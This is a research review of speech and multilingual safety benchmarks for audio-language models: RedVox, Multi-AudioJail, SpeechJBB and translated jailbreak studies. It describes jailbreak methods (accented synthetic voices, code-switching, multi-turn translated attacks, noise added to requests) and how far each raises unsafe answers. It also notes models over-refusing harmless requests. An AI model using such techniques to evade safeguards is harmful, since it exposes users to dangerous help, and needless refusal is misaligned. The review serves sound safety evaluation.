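The right comparison uses the same words in two voices, one slurred and one clear. The tester decides in advance what a good answer to each would be, then checks whether the model's answer changes in the right direction. Synthetic speech suits this design because the tester can change the voice and keep the words and the rest of the recording the same.

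The test also needs cases in which the cue is misleading. Slurred speech can come from dysarthria or alcohol, and a model that refuses to give directions to everyone who slurs would fail many disabled users while scoring well on safety. A tester could add cues that make the cause clear, such as a mention of a speech disorder in one version and background noise from a bar in another.

Judging the answers is harder than in a test of plain harmful requests. Directions to somebody's home aren't harmful in themselves, so a judge that reads only the transcript of the question and the answer would mark them as safe. The judge has to know what the recording contained, either by listening to it or by reading a description. The audio judges in Ivry and Watanabe's study were so unreliable that a description written when the recording was made is probably safer. ARENA, from August 2026, automates testing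 of cases where the transcript is harmless and the harm comes from the sound.

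## Recorded human voices in five languages

RedVox uses recordings of real people instead of synthetic speech. Savoldi and colleagues released it in June 2026 with their survey of 38 models, and they believe it is the first multilingual set of harmful requests built on natural voices. Fifty-two volunteer researchers from seven European institutions prepared the requests and read them aloud. Eighteen worked in English, ten in German, nine in Italian, and eight each in French and Spanish. These counts add up to 53, perhaps because one person worked in two languages. Thirteen of the English speakers were non-native, while everyone else recorded in their native language.

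### How the researchers built the set

The participants adapted entries from two existing text collections. The researchers took 181 stereotypes about social groups from SHADES and 350 harmful requests about crime, drugs, weapons, sexual content and self-harm from M-ALERT, a multilingual safety test. The English speakers covered all 531 entries. The other groups all covered the same subset, about half of the entries.

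Each participant turned each of 30 to 40 entries into two forms. For the spoken form, they read a statement aloud and typed a short question about it. One example pairs the spoken words "The wealthy like to show off their richness" with the typed question "Why is this?" For the typed form, they wrote out the whole request, and the researchers made three versions by attaching six seconds of silence, background noise or the babble of many voices. Each source entry therefore became four entries in RedVox, only one of which contains a participant's voice. The researchers also sent the typed requests without audio.

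The full collection has 6,118 entries and almost ten hours of audio, including 135 minutes of human speech. Half the participants refused to let the researchers publish their contributions, so the released version has 3,414 entries and 26 voices. The main results come from this smaller version so others can reproduce them.

About 80% of the Italian entries remain, but only 34% of the Spanish ones. Spanish and French now have three speakers each and roughly 90 to 100 recordings per language.

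### Sorting and judging the answers

Savoldi and colleagues gave each answer two labels, one for whether it related to the request and one for whether it was safe. Together these produce four classes:

| Class | What the model did |
|---|---|
| Safe | Understood the request and refused it or argued against it |
| Safe by accident | Misunderstood the request and gave a harmless answer |
| Controversial | Gave a borderline answer, for example about something legal in only some countries |
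| Unsafe | Agreed with the harmful content or helped with the request |

The judge was OpenAI's GPT-5.5, which received the typed text, a Whisper transcript of any speech, and the model's answer. To check it, two native speakers per language independently labelled 50 answers, and a third person settled their disagreements. The table below shows the two speakers' agreement with each other (Gwet's AC1) and the judge's agreement with the final human labels (macro F1). Both measures have a maximum of 1. Macro F1 penalises both missed cases and false alarms, and weights rare and common classes equally.

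| Label | Agreement between people | Judge's F1, all answers | Judge's F1, English | Judge's F1, other languages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Related or unrelated | 0.95 | 0.94 | 0.96 | 0.85–0.99 |
| Safe, or anything worse | 0.78 | 0.89 | 0.92 | 0.85–0.90 |
| Safe, controversial or unsafe | 0.65 | 0.79 | 0.89 | 0.73–0.79 |

These are decent figures for a difficult task, and GPT-5.5 did better than Qwen3Guard, an open moderation model, which scored 0.80 and 0.58 on the last two rows. But only nine of the 250 answers were unrelated to the request, so the check on the first label depends on very few cases. People also find it hard to distinguish controversial answers from unsafe ones.

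The judge, GPT-5.5, matched the human labels best in English, which complicates the study's comparison of English with other languages. With 50 answers per language, part of that difference may be chance. The F1 scores also don't show whether the judge was stricter outside English, which would exaggerate the language gap, or more lenient, which would hide some of it. A count of each kind of error in each language would show which happened.

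### Results by model and language

The next table gives results for all eight models. The paper appears to round percentages down in this breakdown, since GPT-realtime-2's 9.9% safe-by-accident rate is listed as 9%.

| Model | Unsafe, overall | Unsafe, English | Unsafe, range for other languages | Controversial | Safe by accident |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-realtime-2 | 1% | 0% | 1–2% | 3% | 9% |
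| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 2% | 1% | 2–4% | 9% | 1% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 3% | 2% | 1–5% | 13% | 0% |
| Qwen3-Omni | 3% | 1% | 2–5% | 7% | 1% |
| Gemma 4 | 5% | 2% | 6–8% | 12% | 2% |
| Qwen2-Audio | 10% | 5% | 12–19% | 13% | 3% |
| Phi-4-Multimodal | 16% | 12% | 15–26% | 16% | 4% |
| Voxtral | 21% | 14% | 24–28% | 18% | 0% |

The three commercial models gave the fewest unsafe answers, but Qwen3-Omni, which anyone can download, gave almost as few as Gemini 3.1 Pro. Voxtral, an open model from Mistral, gave the most. The paper describes Voxtral's unsafe rate as roughly one in four, which is closer to its rate in the non-English languages than to its overall rate of 21%.

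Most models gave more controversial answers than unsafe ones, and stereotypes drew the highest share of controversial answers. Models endorsed flattering generalisations, such as that Germans are hard-working and punctual, and gave anecdotes to support a claim that men can't wash dishes. Whether such answers count as safety failures is partly subjective. The unsafe column is more relevant to readers who care mainly about dangerous instructions.

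The harmful requests in RedVox are undisguised, and each is sent in a single turn. The low rates for commercial models are therefore weak evidence of how they would handle a jailbreak. RedVox also contains no harmless requests, so a model could score well by refusing far too much.

Averaged over the eight models, 5.1% of answers were unsafe in English and 10.0% in the other four languages. A rough estimate from the rounded rates, with each language weighted by its number of entries, puts the unsafe rate outside English about 12 percentage points higher for Voxtral, 9 for Qwen2-Audio, 6 for Phi-4-Multimodal and 5 for Gemma 4. These four models account for about four fifths of the gap. For the other four, the average difference is under 2 points. Their unsafe rates are nearly always higher outside English, but in Spanish, for example, one percentage point is only three or four answers.

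About three quarters of the entries are typed requests accompanied by silence or noise, so both averages behind the language gap mostly describe how the models handle typed text alongside an irrelevant recording. The gap for spoken requests alone could be larger or smaller.

The English figure also covers a different set of requests. English speakers adapted twice as many entries as the other groups, and each participant who refused release removed a different batch. In the released data, dangerous requests (as opposed to stereotypes) make up 79% of the French entries and 63% of the Spanish ones. Savoldi and colleagues found that the smaller set ranks the models almost exactly as the full set does, with a correlation of 0.98, but this doesn't show that the differences between languages are also stable. Comparing only the requests that remain in all five languages would be a better test, if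 there are enough of them.

Most of the English speakers in RedVox were non-native, while the speakers of the other four languages were native. If models handle non-native speech worse, the English results are worse than they would be with native speakers, and the real speech gap between English and the other languages would be wider than RedVox's results suggest.

All five languages are European and well served by current models. Evidence from typed requests is mixed on whether the gap is bigger for languages with less training data. Koyejo (2026), in *Why Do Safety Guardrails Degrade Across Languages?*, reports that 22 of 61 model configurations tested in ten languages were more vulnerable in English than in low-resource languages. We can't tell from RedVox whether the gap would be larger or smaller for speech in, say, Yoruba or Khmer.

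### From text to audio to speech

Savoldi and colleagues compared forms of input by the combined rate of unsafe and controversial answers. In the open models, this rate was generally lowest for typed text alone, higher for typed text with a recording of silence or noise, and highest for speech. For spoken requests, it ranged from 10% to 44% across the models.

The comparison between text alone and text with audio is well controlled, because the typed words are identical and only an irrelevant recording is added. Adding the recording raised Voxtral's combined rate by up to 20 percentage points. Qwen3-Omni was the only open model that was mostly unaffected, with an increase for just one of the three kinds of recording. Yang and colleagues found a similar effect in 2024 when they attached silence or noise to typed questions. The effect has now appeared in newer models and with requests in five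 languages, so it is unlikely to be specific to the models they tested.

The further change from audio to speech is harder to interpret because the wording changes too. A typed safety request usually asks for something directly. In the spoken form, the participant declares an intention aloud and then types a request for, say, tips. The typed part is harmless by itself, and the model must combine it with the recording to infer what the user wants. An increase in harmful answers could therefore come from the sound of speech, the new wording or the splitting of the request.

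The spoken and typed forms are more closely matched for the stereotypes. Both can use the same statement and the same question, with the statement spoken in one and typed in the other. The paper reports the rise for stereotypes and dangerous requests together, so reporting them separately would be an easy improvement. Another would be to type out the spoken statement, add the follow-up question and attach a silent recording, so that the words are the same as in the spoken form. The researchers already have transcripts for every recording, so this would need no new volunteers.

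No condition delivers the whole request by voice, although that is how people normally use a voice assistant. The researchers left out such a condition because they expected more misunderstandings, citing *Do What I Say* (Züfle, Papi and colleagues, 2026). That paper provides instructions that native speakers wrote and recorded, with ten versions of each, ranging from formal to casual. On tasks with text output, models appeared significantly more capable with typed instructions than with spoken ones. On tasks with spoken output, spoken instructions worked as well or better.

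That is a reasonable justification, given how few volunteers there were. But misunderstandings also happen in real calls. An all-speech condition might have produced fewer unsafe answers and more that were safe by accident, and the four response classes were designed to tell these apart. RedVox measures what happens when part of a request is spoken, so its rates shouldn't be read as failure rates for voice products.

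### Misunderstandings and non-native speakers

GPT-realtime-2 has the best safety record in the table but also by far the most misunderstandings, with 9.9% of its answers safe only because it misunderstood the request. This rate covers all four kinds of entry, so it doesn't measure how often the model misheard speech. The model misunderstood about a tenth of the spoken requests if the misunderstandings were spread evenly, or about 40% if they all came from spoken requests.

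Using a conditional rate, which excludes misunderstood requests, wouldn't change GPT-realtime-2's place in the overall ranking. Its combined rate of unsafe and controversial answers would rise from about 5% to between 5% and 6%, still well below the next model's. The speech-only rate could change much more if most of the misunderstandings occurred in speech.

The model's safe-by-accident rate was 16% in German and 8% or 9% in the other four languages. German is widely spoken, and the released German recordings come from only four people, so one or two voices that the model processed poorly might explain much of the difference.

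For English, Savoldi and colleagues compared answers to native and non-native speakers using the spoken requests in the full collection. They ranked the four classes from best to worst as safe, safe by accident, controversial and unsafe. The effect size, r, has a simple meaning. Pick one answer to a non-native speaker and one to a native speaker at random. Then:

r = probability that the non-native speaker's answer is in the worse class − probability that the native speaker's is

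Six of the eight models did significantly worse with non-native speakers, but for most of them r was below 0.1, which is negligible. Gemma 4 and Voxtral showed small effects. GPT-realtime-2 had an r of 0.346, mainly because it misunderstood non-native speakers more often and so gave them more answers that were safe by accident. The scale counts such an answer as worse than a refusal, so a high r doesn't necessarily mean that non-native speakers received more harmful answers.

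The comparison is weak because it includes only five native speakers and 13 non-native ones. Each person also recorded different requests, which may account for some of the apparent effect of accent. The statistical test treats every answer as independent, although many are responses to the same speaker. GPT-realtime-2's result is large enough to take seriously, but the test needs to be repeated with both groups reading the same sentences.

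Results for men and women show no consistent pattern. GPT-realtime-2 did slightly worse with men and Phi-4-Multimodal with women, and the other six models showed no significant difference. Nine of the ten German speakers were men and six of the eight French speakers were women, so differences between languages could easily be mistaken for differences between sexes. For example, GPT-realtime-2's worse result for men may be partly due to its trouble with German.

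### What it is like to record a harmful request

After the recordings, the researchers asked participants to rate, from 1 to 5, how comfortable they felt creating and releasing different kinds of material. The reported percentages are all consistent with 39 respondents, so about a quarter of the participants probably didn't answer.

Respondents were generally comfortable with text, giving an average comfort rating of at least 4 even for releasing harmful typed requests. Average comfort was lower for voice, including recordings of harmless material, and fell sharply for releasing recordings of harmful requests, which 61.5% of respondents found uncomfortable or very uncomfortable. The respondents were researchers who worked on speech or AI safety and accepted that the work was important. Members of the public might be even more reluctant, though they might also know less about what others can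 do with a recorded voice.

More than half the respondents (56.4%) said that saying a harmful request aloud made them feel more personally responsible for it than writing it did, and another 23.1% said it probably did. Some also mentioned the difficulty of finding somewhere private to speak, which typing doesn't require. One of the categories is self-harm, and a colleague who overheard such a request wouldn't know it was a test.

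The researchers limited the number of requests per person, encouraged short sessions and breaks, opened a channel for questions and concerns, and let participants skip any request. These sensible precautions help with the distress of handling the material, but they do little about what happens to a recording after its release.

If a recording is separated from its explanation, someone who hears a familiar voice announce a plan to buy an illegal gun may never learn that the speaker was reading from a list. Among the respondents, 43.6% worried about people identifying their voice and 17.9% probably did. Removing names from the files doesn't remove the risk that someone will recognize the voice. In *The Model Hears You*, He, Qi and colleagues note that models that process speech directly receive audio that preserves cues to a speaker's identity and other sensitive attributes, and that misusing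 these could have legal implications.

### Consent and repeatable research

Participants in RedVox agreed separately to take part and to have their data released, and could withdraw from either at any time. By contrast, the French AI lab Kyutai states in the *Terms of Use* for its voice-donation project that it will build an open dataset, under a licence such as Creative Commons CC0, and advises people who are uncomfortable with this not to contribute. That condition is reasonable for harmless speech, but if RedVox had imposed it, the project might have lost half its participants at the start and been unable to compare the released data with the full set.

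The study could have asked for separate consent to release text and recordings. When participants refused release, their typed requests were removed along with their recordings, although the typed requests contain no voice and respondents were fairly comfortable about publishing text. Separate consent would probably have saved many of the typed requests. It would also have kept more of the same requests available in every language.

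Text is easier to share than voice recordings. tech.africa's *African crowd builds 4,216 AI safety tests in 8 languages* describes a public benchmark of written tests from July 2026, for which 320 people submitted more than 42,000 attempts to make a language model misbehave. The published set includes work from 307 of those people. Privacy may explain part of the difference in scale between the two projects, because nobody in the African project had to attach their voice to a harmful request, but the projects also recruited differently and had different aims.

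RedVox is available only to people who accept a licence restricting its use. This makes casual misuse less likely, but the researchers can't retrieve a file once somebody has downloaded it. Participants' right to withdraw also makes studies harder to repeat, because a later study would use a slightly different dataset if someone left. Spanish has three voices, so one withdrawal could remove a third of its speakers. Dated versions of the dataset and published scores for each request would at least let others see which results a withdrawal affected.

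Nearly half the respondents (48.7%) wanted technology to disguise their voices. But a disguise may alter the features that make human recordings useful for safety testing, such as accent and rhythm. Researchers would have to run the original and disguised recordings through the models privately and check that the answers are similar. If the answers differ substantially, the disguised recordings are effectively another set of artificial voices.

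Savoldi and colleagues would have preferred a platform where developers submit their models, which would have kept the recordings under the researchers' control and let them use all the voices. They had no funding to keep one running. The tests themselves are cheap by comparison, at about $138 to run the full collection through the three commercial models and about $78 for the released part.

To test the commercial models on the full collection, the researchers had to send Google and OpenAI all the recordings, including those of people who had refused public release. Consent to take part may well have covered this. Anyone planning a similar study should tell participants which companies will receive their recordings and how long each may keep them, since people who object to public release may object just as strongly to a company keeping a copy.

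## Comparing English with other languages

An English-only test can establish that a weakness exists. If a model helps an English speaker commit fraud, that is a failure regardless of how the model behaves in Italian. A low attack success rate in English is much weaker evidence about other languages, such as Portuguese, because it covers only English requests in the voices the study used. The rate in another language could be higher or lower, since Koyejo found many models more vulnerable in English than in languages with little training data.

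Testing more languages is the obvious remedy, but a raw gap between two languages may have little to do with a model's safeguards.

### What can produce a gap

| Possible cause | What happens | Control |
|---|---|---|
| Weaker safeguards | The model understands the request but refuses less often | Type the request in a translation that native speakers have checked, and count only requests the model understood |
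| Poorer translation | The request becomes milder, vaguer or meaningless | Send the machine translation and a native speaker's corrected version to the same model |
| Worse speech recognition | The model loses or changes some words | Compare the text, a recogniser's transcript and the recording in each language |
| An unfamiliar synthetic voice | The voice mispronounces words or sounds unlike the speech in the model's training | Have several people and several synthetic voices read the same sentences |
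| A less accurate judge | The judge misses harm, or sees it where there is none | Have people label a sample of answers in every language, including English |

Most of these problems can raise or lower the rate. A literal translation of "launder money" may lower it by turning the request into a question about washing banknotes, so that a harmless answer counts as safe. Another mistranslation may raise it by removing only the word that would have triggered a refusal. Speech recognition errors can have both effects too. A higher rate in another language is therefore poor evidence of weaker safety training until a study has dealt with the other four causes, and a lower rate may not mean that the model is safer in that language.

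### The four-cell comparison

To test whether speech widens the gap between languages, a study needs four results from the same model on the same requests. The numbers below are invented.

| | Typed | Spoken | Effect of speech |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | 4% | 6% | +2 points |
| Other language | 7% | 15% | +8 points |
| Language gap | 3 points | 9 points | +6 points |

The bottom right figure is the interaction, the amount by which the effect of speech differs between the languages:

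interaction = (spoken other − typed other) − (spoken English − typed English) = (15 − 7) − (6 − 4) = 6 points

Speech adds 2 points to the rate in English, and switching to the other language adds 3 points for typed requests. Adding both to the typed English rate of 4% predicts 9% for spoken requests in the other language, but the actual rate is 15%. Testing only English or only typed requests would miss the extra 6 points.

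The subtraction also narrows down the causes. A poor translation or a judge that reads the other language badly affects both the typed and spoken versions, so neither is likely to produce a large interaction by itself. The subtraction doesn't remove these effects perfectly, because a clumsy sentence may be harder to follow when heard than when read. A large interaction suggests a problem with speech recognition or the synthetic voice, or safeguards that are weaker for speech in that language.

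Poor comprehension can make an interaction look smaller than it is. Suppose the model understood 99% of the typed English requests, 97% of the spoken English ones, 95% of the typed ones in the other language and 75% of the spoken ones, and that every unsafe answer followed a request it understood. The unsafe rates among understood requests are then 4.0%, 6.2%, 7.4% and 20.0%, in the same order, and the interaction grows from 6 to 10.5 percentage points.

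The size of an interaction also depends on whether it is measured in ratios or percentage points. If the last cell were 10.5% instead of 15%, speech would multiply the rate by 1.5 in both languages, so there would be no interaction in ratios but an interaction of 1.5 percentage points. Publishing all four rates lets readers calculate either.

Changing the input form can affect safety much more in one language than in another, at least with images. In *Beyond Words*, Derner and Batistič (2025) sent harmful requests in seven languages, both as text and as pictures of that text. For GPT-4.1-mini, switching from text to pictures raised the attack success rate from 1% to 5% in English and from 2% to 21% in Slovenian. Testing with text alone would have made the two languages look almost equally safe.

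### Six languages, typed and spoken

*Multilingual and Multi-Accent Jailbreaking of Audio LLMs* (Roh, Shejwalkar and Houmansadr, 2025) filled all four cells for speech. Its test, Multi-AudioJail, uses the 520 English requests in AdvBench. Microsoft's translation service translated them into five other languages, and synthetic voices read them aloud. The researchers tested five open models (Qwen2-Audio, DiVA, MERaLiON, MiniCPM-o-2.6 and Ultravox), with Llama Guard 3 as the judge. The last column below comes from a separate comprehension test, in which the models answered 100 spoken common-sense questions per language.

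| Language | Typed | Spoken | Effect of speech | Spoken questions answered correctly |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 2.38% | 2.02% | −0.36 points | 90.4% |
| French | 3.53% | 4.79% | +1.26 points | 58.0% |
| Spanish | 3.15% | 5.44% | +2.29 points | 65.8% |
| German | 3.92% | 12.31% | +8.39 points | 63.2% |
| Italian | 4.07% | 6.54% | +2.47 points | 65.0% |
| Portuguese | 6.13% | 6.29% | +0.16 points | 62.2% |

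The average success rate for the other five languages was 1.8 points higher than for English in text and 5.1 points higher in audio, so the gap was about 3.3 points wider in audio. Across all six languages, the success rate for audio was 1.6 times that for text, or 1.3 times without German. The 3.1 ratio that the paper's abstract gives for multilingual audio is for German alone.

All five models gave more unsafe answers to spoken German than to typed German, which suggests a shared cause. The translation is unlikely to be the cause, because the rate for typed German is unremarkable. The models also answered about as many German questions correctly as Italian or Portuguese ones. Two good candidates are the speech recognition model Whisper, which all five use in some version, and the recordings, which were the same for all five and used only a couple of synthetic voices per language. If those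 voices stressed or slurred certain German words oddly, every model would have been affected. Testing a second set of voices and a few human recordings would be an easy way to check, but outsiders can't inspect the original recordings because, according to Savoldi and colleagues, the team released only its English data.

The comprehension scores suggest that the raw rates understate the gap. If those scores equalled the share of requests each model understood, and misunderstood requests never drew unsafe answers, counting only understood requests would raise the spoken rate from 2.0% to 2.2% in English and from 12.3% to 19.5% in German. These estimates are rough, because answering a common-sense question takes knowledge as well as hearing. The paper doesn't say that the questions were translations of one another, so they may have been harder in some languages. Without a typed version of the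 questions, a low score could also mean that a model is weak in German generally. The published word error rates cover only recordings that the researchers had altered, so they don't help here.

Roh and colleagues also chose the models in a way that may have favoured English. They looked for models with low attack success rates on VoiceBench, an English-speech leaderboard for voice assistants, and the five they picked had rates of 1.7% to 5.2%. Models chosen for doing well in English will tend to do worse in languages that were not used to choose them.

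In a further test, altering the audio raised the rates much more, and the increase varied widely by model, language and type of alteration.

### The disagreement over accents

Roh and colleagues also tested accented English, using 400 requests per voice. They call one group of accents "natural" and the other "synthetic", although text-to-speech software produced both. The natural group used voices trained on the English of Australia, Kenya, Nigeria, the Philippines, Singapore and South Africa. The synthetic group used voices built for other languages, such as Japanese or Arabic, to read English text.

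The average attack success rate was 2.5% for the natural group and 11.4% for the synthetic group. Within the synthetic group, the rate ranged from 2.8% for the Chinese voices to 19.3% for the Japanese ones. The seven accents listed in that group average 12.8%, which is higher than the published 11.4%. An unlisted eighth accent with a rate near 1.7% would explain the difference, and the dataset does contain eight accents. The published average probably includes American voices, since the missing accent's implied rates for each model resemble those for American English.

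Savoldi and colleagues used real speakers and found negligible or statistically insignificant differences between native and non-native English in five of eight models. They contrast this with the strong accent effects in Multi-AudioJail.

The two studies conflict less than this suggests. The voices trained on accented English had an average rate of 2.5%, barely above the 2.0% for American English, which agrees fairly well with most of the human recordings. The large effects came from voices reading a language they weren't built for. A Japanese person with a strong accent has still learned English, but a voice built for Japanese may be unable to produce some English sounds and may pronounce English spellings by Japanese rules, so its speech could be unlike any human accent. Roh and colleagues published no word error rates for these voices, so it isn't clear how intelligible they were.

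Several other differences could have contributed:

- In Multi-AudioJail, the model had to get the whole request from the recording. In RedVox, a typed follow-up question gave it part of the request in clean text, which may have made up for some unclear speech.
- Multi-AudioJail counts only unsafe answers. RedVox ranks four classes of answer, and misunderstandings caused much of its largest accent effect.
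- Every voice in Multi-AudioJail read the same requests. The speakers in RedVox recorded different ones, and only 18 people recorded in English, so the study could easily have missed a moderate effect.
- The RedVox speakers worked at European institutions, and many may have first languages close to English. This can't be the whole explanation, though, because the Spanish and Portuguese voices in Multi-AudioJail had rates of 14% and 16%.

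The choice of models may also matter, because accent may affect some models more than others. Qwen2-Audio is the only model that both studies tested. The survey *Audio Jailbreaks in Large Audio-Language Models* (2026) describes an earlier study by Cheng and colleagues in which certain accents weakened the safeguards of the SALMONN models.

A direct test would compare recordings of the same sentences by native speakers, non-native speakers and both kinds of synthetic voice. If the human recordings and the accent-trained voices gave similar rates but the mismatched voices gave different ones, the effect would come from the synthesis software. Researchers should also have people transcribe every recording to check whether the mismatched voices are intelligible.

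### Two languages in one sentence

Bilingual speakers often mix languages within a sentence, which is called code-switching. *SpeechJBB* (Ceccatelli, Jeon and Adelani, 2026) tested how this affects nine models: GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Pro, Gemma 3n, Gemma 4, Qwen2.5-Omni, Qwen3-Omni, Voxtral, SALMONN and Audio Flamingo 3. It used 100 harmful requests and 100 harmless ones on matching topics from JailbreakBench, an existing English set. A translation model translated them into German, Spanish, French and Italian, and GPT-4o mixed the versions to make code-switched requests in ten language pairs.

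A reviewer who is native or near-native in all five languages checked the wording and the recordings, and the team regenerated anything that failed. The researchers also measured the quality of the unmixed speech with a speech recogniser and with UTMOS, an automatic estimate of how natural a listener would find it:

| Language | Word error rate | Naturalness (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|
| English | 5.4% | 4.2 |
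| German | 6.2% | 3.8 |
| Spanish | 2.4% | 3.5 |
| French | 7.2% | 3.4 |
| Italian | 4.1% | 3.4 |

English sounded the most natural, but the recogniser did better on Spanish and Italian, so the two checks catch different faults. For mixed speech, the researchers measured only naturalness. Pairs that include English averaged 3.7 and the others 3.6, a difference too small to explain much.

The accent in the mixed recordings is a bigger concern, because the experiment can't fully separate the effect of mixing languages from that of the voice. One synthetic speaker read everything, using the settings for each sentence's main language, so Italian words inside a German sentence had a German accent. Ceccatelli and colleagues chose this deliberately, because fluent code-switchers often sound like that. But a voice set up for one language was still reading another, much as in the Multi-AudioJail recordings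 with the highest rates.

The judge, GPT-4.1, sorted answers into refusals, "deflections" (off-topic answers that neither refuse nor help) and jailbroken answers, which help at least partly. These are the averages over nine models:

| | One language | English and another language | Two languages other than English |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful requests: refused | 81.5% | 79.3% | 69.8% |
| Harmful requests: deflected | 2.0% | 3.7% | 9.3% |
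| Harmful requests: jailbroken | 16.4% | 17.0% | 20.9% |
| Harmless requests: carried out | 70.9% | 67.6% | 55.7% |
| Harmless requests: deflected | 4.6% | 7.4% | 16.7% |

Ceccatelli and colleagues conclude that English has a stabilising effect, since mixtures without it are the most dangerous. But the one-language average includes English, typically the safest of the five, while the last column excludes it. Each pair should be compared with its own two languages. Suppose the rate for English alone were 10%. The other four languages would have to average 18.0% to give the overall 16.4%. If mixing had no effect, the expected rates would be 14.0% for pairs with English and 18.0% for pairs without it. The actual rates are both about 3 points higher. On that assumption, mixing raises the rate by about the same amount with or without English, and the difference between the two kinds of pair comes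 from the languages themselves. The researchers could settle this with the results they already have for each language.

Their argument about comprehension is more persuasive. Models do understand mixed speech less well, since off-topic answers to harmless requests become more than three times as common. If poorer comprehension were the only effect, harmful requests should also draw more off-topic answers and fewer jailbroken ones, but jailbroken answers increased. If the share of harmless requests that models deflected is also the share they misunderstood, the jailbreak rate among understood requests rises from 17.2% for one language to 25.1% for two languages other than English, a wider gap than in the raw figures.

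The argument has a weakness, because a model may understand a request's topic but miss the word that reveals its purpose. Harmful requests are often close in subject to their harmless matches. For example, one may be about breaking into a company's network and the other about how security testers examine it. A model that mistook the harmful version for the harmless one would give an on-topic answer, which the judge might count as jailbroken. Poor comprehension can therefore raise the rate as well as lower it. The judge also agreed with people least often on mixtures without English.

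The researchers added three standard comprehension tests of spoken maths problems, transcription and sorting speech by topic. Voxtral solved 72.9% of the maths problems but gave jailbroken answers to 48.3% of harmful requests. Gemini solved 97.9% and did so for 4.8%. Good comprehension evidently doesn't guarantee safety. However, each test used one language at a time, so the scores don't show how well any model understood the recordings that mixed languages. The harmless requests are a better control because they were constructed in the same way as the harmful ones.

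SALMONN's refusals are poor evidence that it detected any danger. Its jailbroken answers fell from 24.8% to 10.7% as languages mixed, but it also refused 61.8% of harmless requests in one language and 69.2% in mixtures without English, and it failed the transcription test almost completely.

*SpeechJBB* has no typed condition, so it leaves open whether mixing languages is more dangerous in speech than in text. Typing the same mixed sentences to the same models would answer that and remove the problem of the accent.

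### Machine translation and native speakers

Translation is the only problem in the table at the start of this section that can spoil a typed test as easily as a spoken one. *Multilingual Jailbreaking of LLMs Using Low-Resource Languages* (Marx and Dunaiski, 2026) studied typed requests in Afrikaans, Kiswahili (Swahili), isiXhosa and isiZulu, languages with little text online for models to learn from. Single translated requests seldom worked, and their success rate in any of the languages exceeded 10% only against DeepSeek's model. Spreading a request over several messages worked much more often.

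Marx and Dunaiski ran the conversations in two ways. In the automated arm, Google Translate converted 55 conversations that had already jailbroken models in English, and a program sent the messages one by one. In the human arm, native speakers corrected the opening message and then carried on the conversation themselves. The average success rate was 59.8% in the automated arm and 75.8% in the human arm, and they conclude that translation quality is the critical factor.

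| Language | Automated | Human | Change | Change minus the change for English |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 72.7% | 88.1% | +15.3 points | – |
| Afrikaans | 69.4% | 89.4% | +20.0 points | +4.7 points |
| Kiswahili | 62.3% | 63.3% | +1.0 points | −14.3 points |
| isiXhosa | 45.7% | 58.0% | +12.3 points | −3.0 points |
| isiZulu | 49.1% | 61.7% | +12.7 points | −2.7 points |

The English row undermines that conclusion. The English conversations involved no translation, yet the human testers raised the success rate by 15.3 points, a larger gain than in any other language except Afrikaans. If better translation were the main reason for the improvement, the other African languages should also have gained more than English.

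The arms also differed in several other ways. The program followed a fixed script whatever the model replied, while people adapted to each answer and could send up to ten messages. The human testers labelled their own conversations as harmful or harmless, while the researchers classified the automated ones from translations back into English. The human arm used three models, while the automated percentages are all consistent with 385 conversations, or 55 on each of seven models. Claude 3.5 Haiku was the most resistant of the seven.

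The averages are also inconsistent. The 59.8% weights all five languages equally, including English, but the same calculation for the human arm gives 72.1% instead of the published 75.8%. The published figure probably gives more weight to languages with more conversations, such as Afrikaans. The paper's conclusion gives different averages, 59.5% and 77.1%, and reports gains of about 30 points for isiXhosa and isiZulu instead of 12 or 13. Those larger gains are close to what the most successful tester in each language achieved.

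Success depended heavily on the tester's skill. The three isiZulu testers' success rates ranged from 29% to 79%, a wider spread than the difference between the arms in any language. Kiswahili had only one tester, so its tiny gain may reflect that person's approach.

The study still gives good reason to distrust low attack success rates from machine-translated tests. In the automated arm, isiXhosa and isiZulu had the lowest success rates but also more irrelevant or nonsensical answers, so some of the apparent safety was accidental. The translations may have been poor, or the models may have been bad at those languages. Attack success correlated strongly with translation quality (up to 0.92, where 1 is perfect), but the two languages with the worst translations are also the two with the least text online, so the correlation doesn't distinguish between the two explanations.

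Automatic quality checks don't catch every translation problem. Marx and Dunaiski translated every message back into English, compared it with the original and kept only the best matches, which left 55 of 537 conversations. This catches lost meaning, but a phrase that no isiZulu speaker would say can still translate back correctly. The filter may also favour short, plain messages.

To isolate the effect of translation errors, researchers could run each script twice on the same models, once in the machine translation and once after a native speaker has corrected every message. Raters would label the answers without knowing which version they came from. In a spoken test, the native speaker should correct the script before it is recorded, because a bad translation sounds as fluent as a good one in a synthetic voice.

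### Translated requests and local ones

Even a perfectly translated safety test covers only the harms its original writers considered. Lemofouet, Uzor and colleagues (2026) reviewed 50 studies in *LLM Safety Alignment in Low-Resource Languages* and found that translated English tests don't adequately represent culturally specific harms. They cite work by Inuwa-Dutse in which a model answering in Hausa, a major West African language, described toxic local products as safe for people. A translated English test would probably miss this failure because its writers wouldn't have thought to ask about those products.

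Parallel translation is still the only simple way to compare languages, because it keeps the task roughly constant. If one team writes 200 requests about dangers in northern Nigeria and another writes 200 about dangers in France, a higher failure rate in Hausa may only mean that the Hausa requests were harder. But a parallel set has to leave out content that doesn't apply in every language. RedVox, for example, takes from its source collection only stereotypes that apply to all five of its languages, so it excludes any prejudice found only in Italy.

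How harmful a request is can also depend on the country or language. Asking about buying a certain weapon may be routine in one country and evidence of a crime in another, and an insult can lose its force or gain a different one in translation. In such cases, a word-for-word translation differs in severity from the original request. Translators can instead adapt the request to pose a similar danger in the new setting, but the comparison then depends on their judgement of what is similar. According to Lemofouet and colleagues, LinguaSafe, a text-based test in 12 languages, combines direct translations, adapted requests and requests written by native speakers.

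A speech study could do the same if it reported the groups separately. The parallel requests would supply the four-cell comparison, and the local ones would show what that comparison misses. Researchers could also translate the local requests into English and run them again. If a model recommends a poisonous product in English as readily as in Hausa, it probably lacks knowledge about the product, and better Hausa safety training alone wouldn't fix that. If it gives a warning only in English, the failure depends on the language.

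Local requests are also harder to test by voice. They contain names, slang and products that may be rare in speech recognition training data, and a synthetic voice may mispronounce them. A model could then seem safe on these requests because it failed to recognize the words that made them dangerous. Recordings by local people and a separate comprehension check are most worth the expense for these requests.

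## Repeated runs, sample size and scoring errors

A difference in results between typed and spoken prompts, or between two languages, means little if repeating the test could easily change it. Results can vary because models answer partly at random, companies update their services, and judges make scoring mistakes. Testers can estimate how much these factors affect the results by repeating a study, but they need to decide which parts to repeat.

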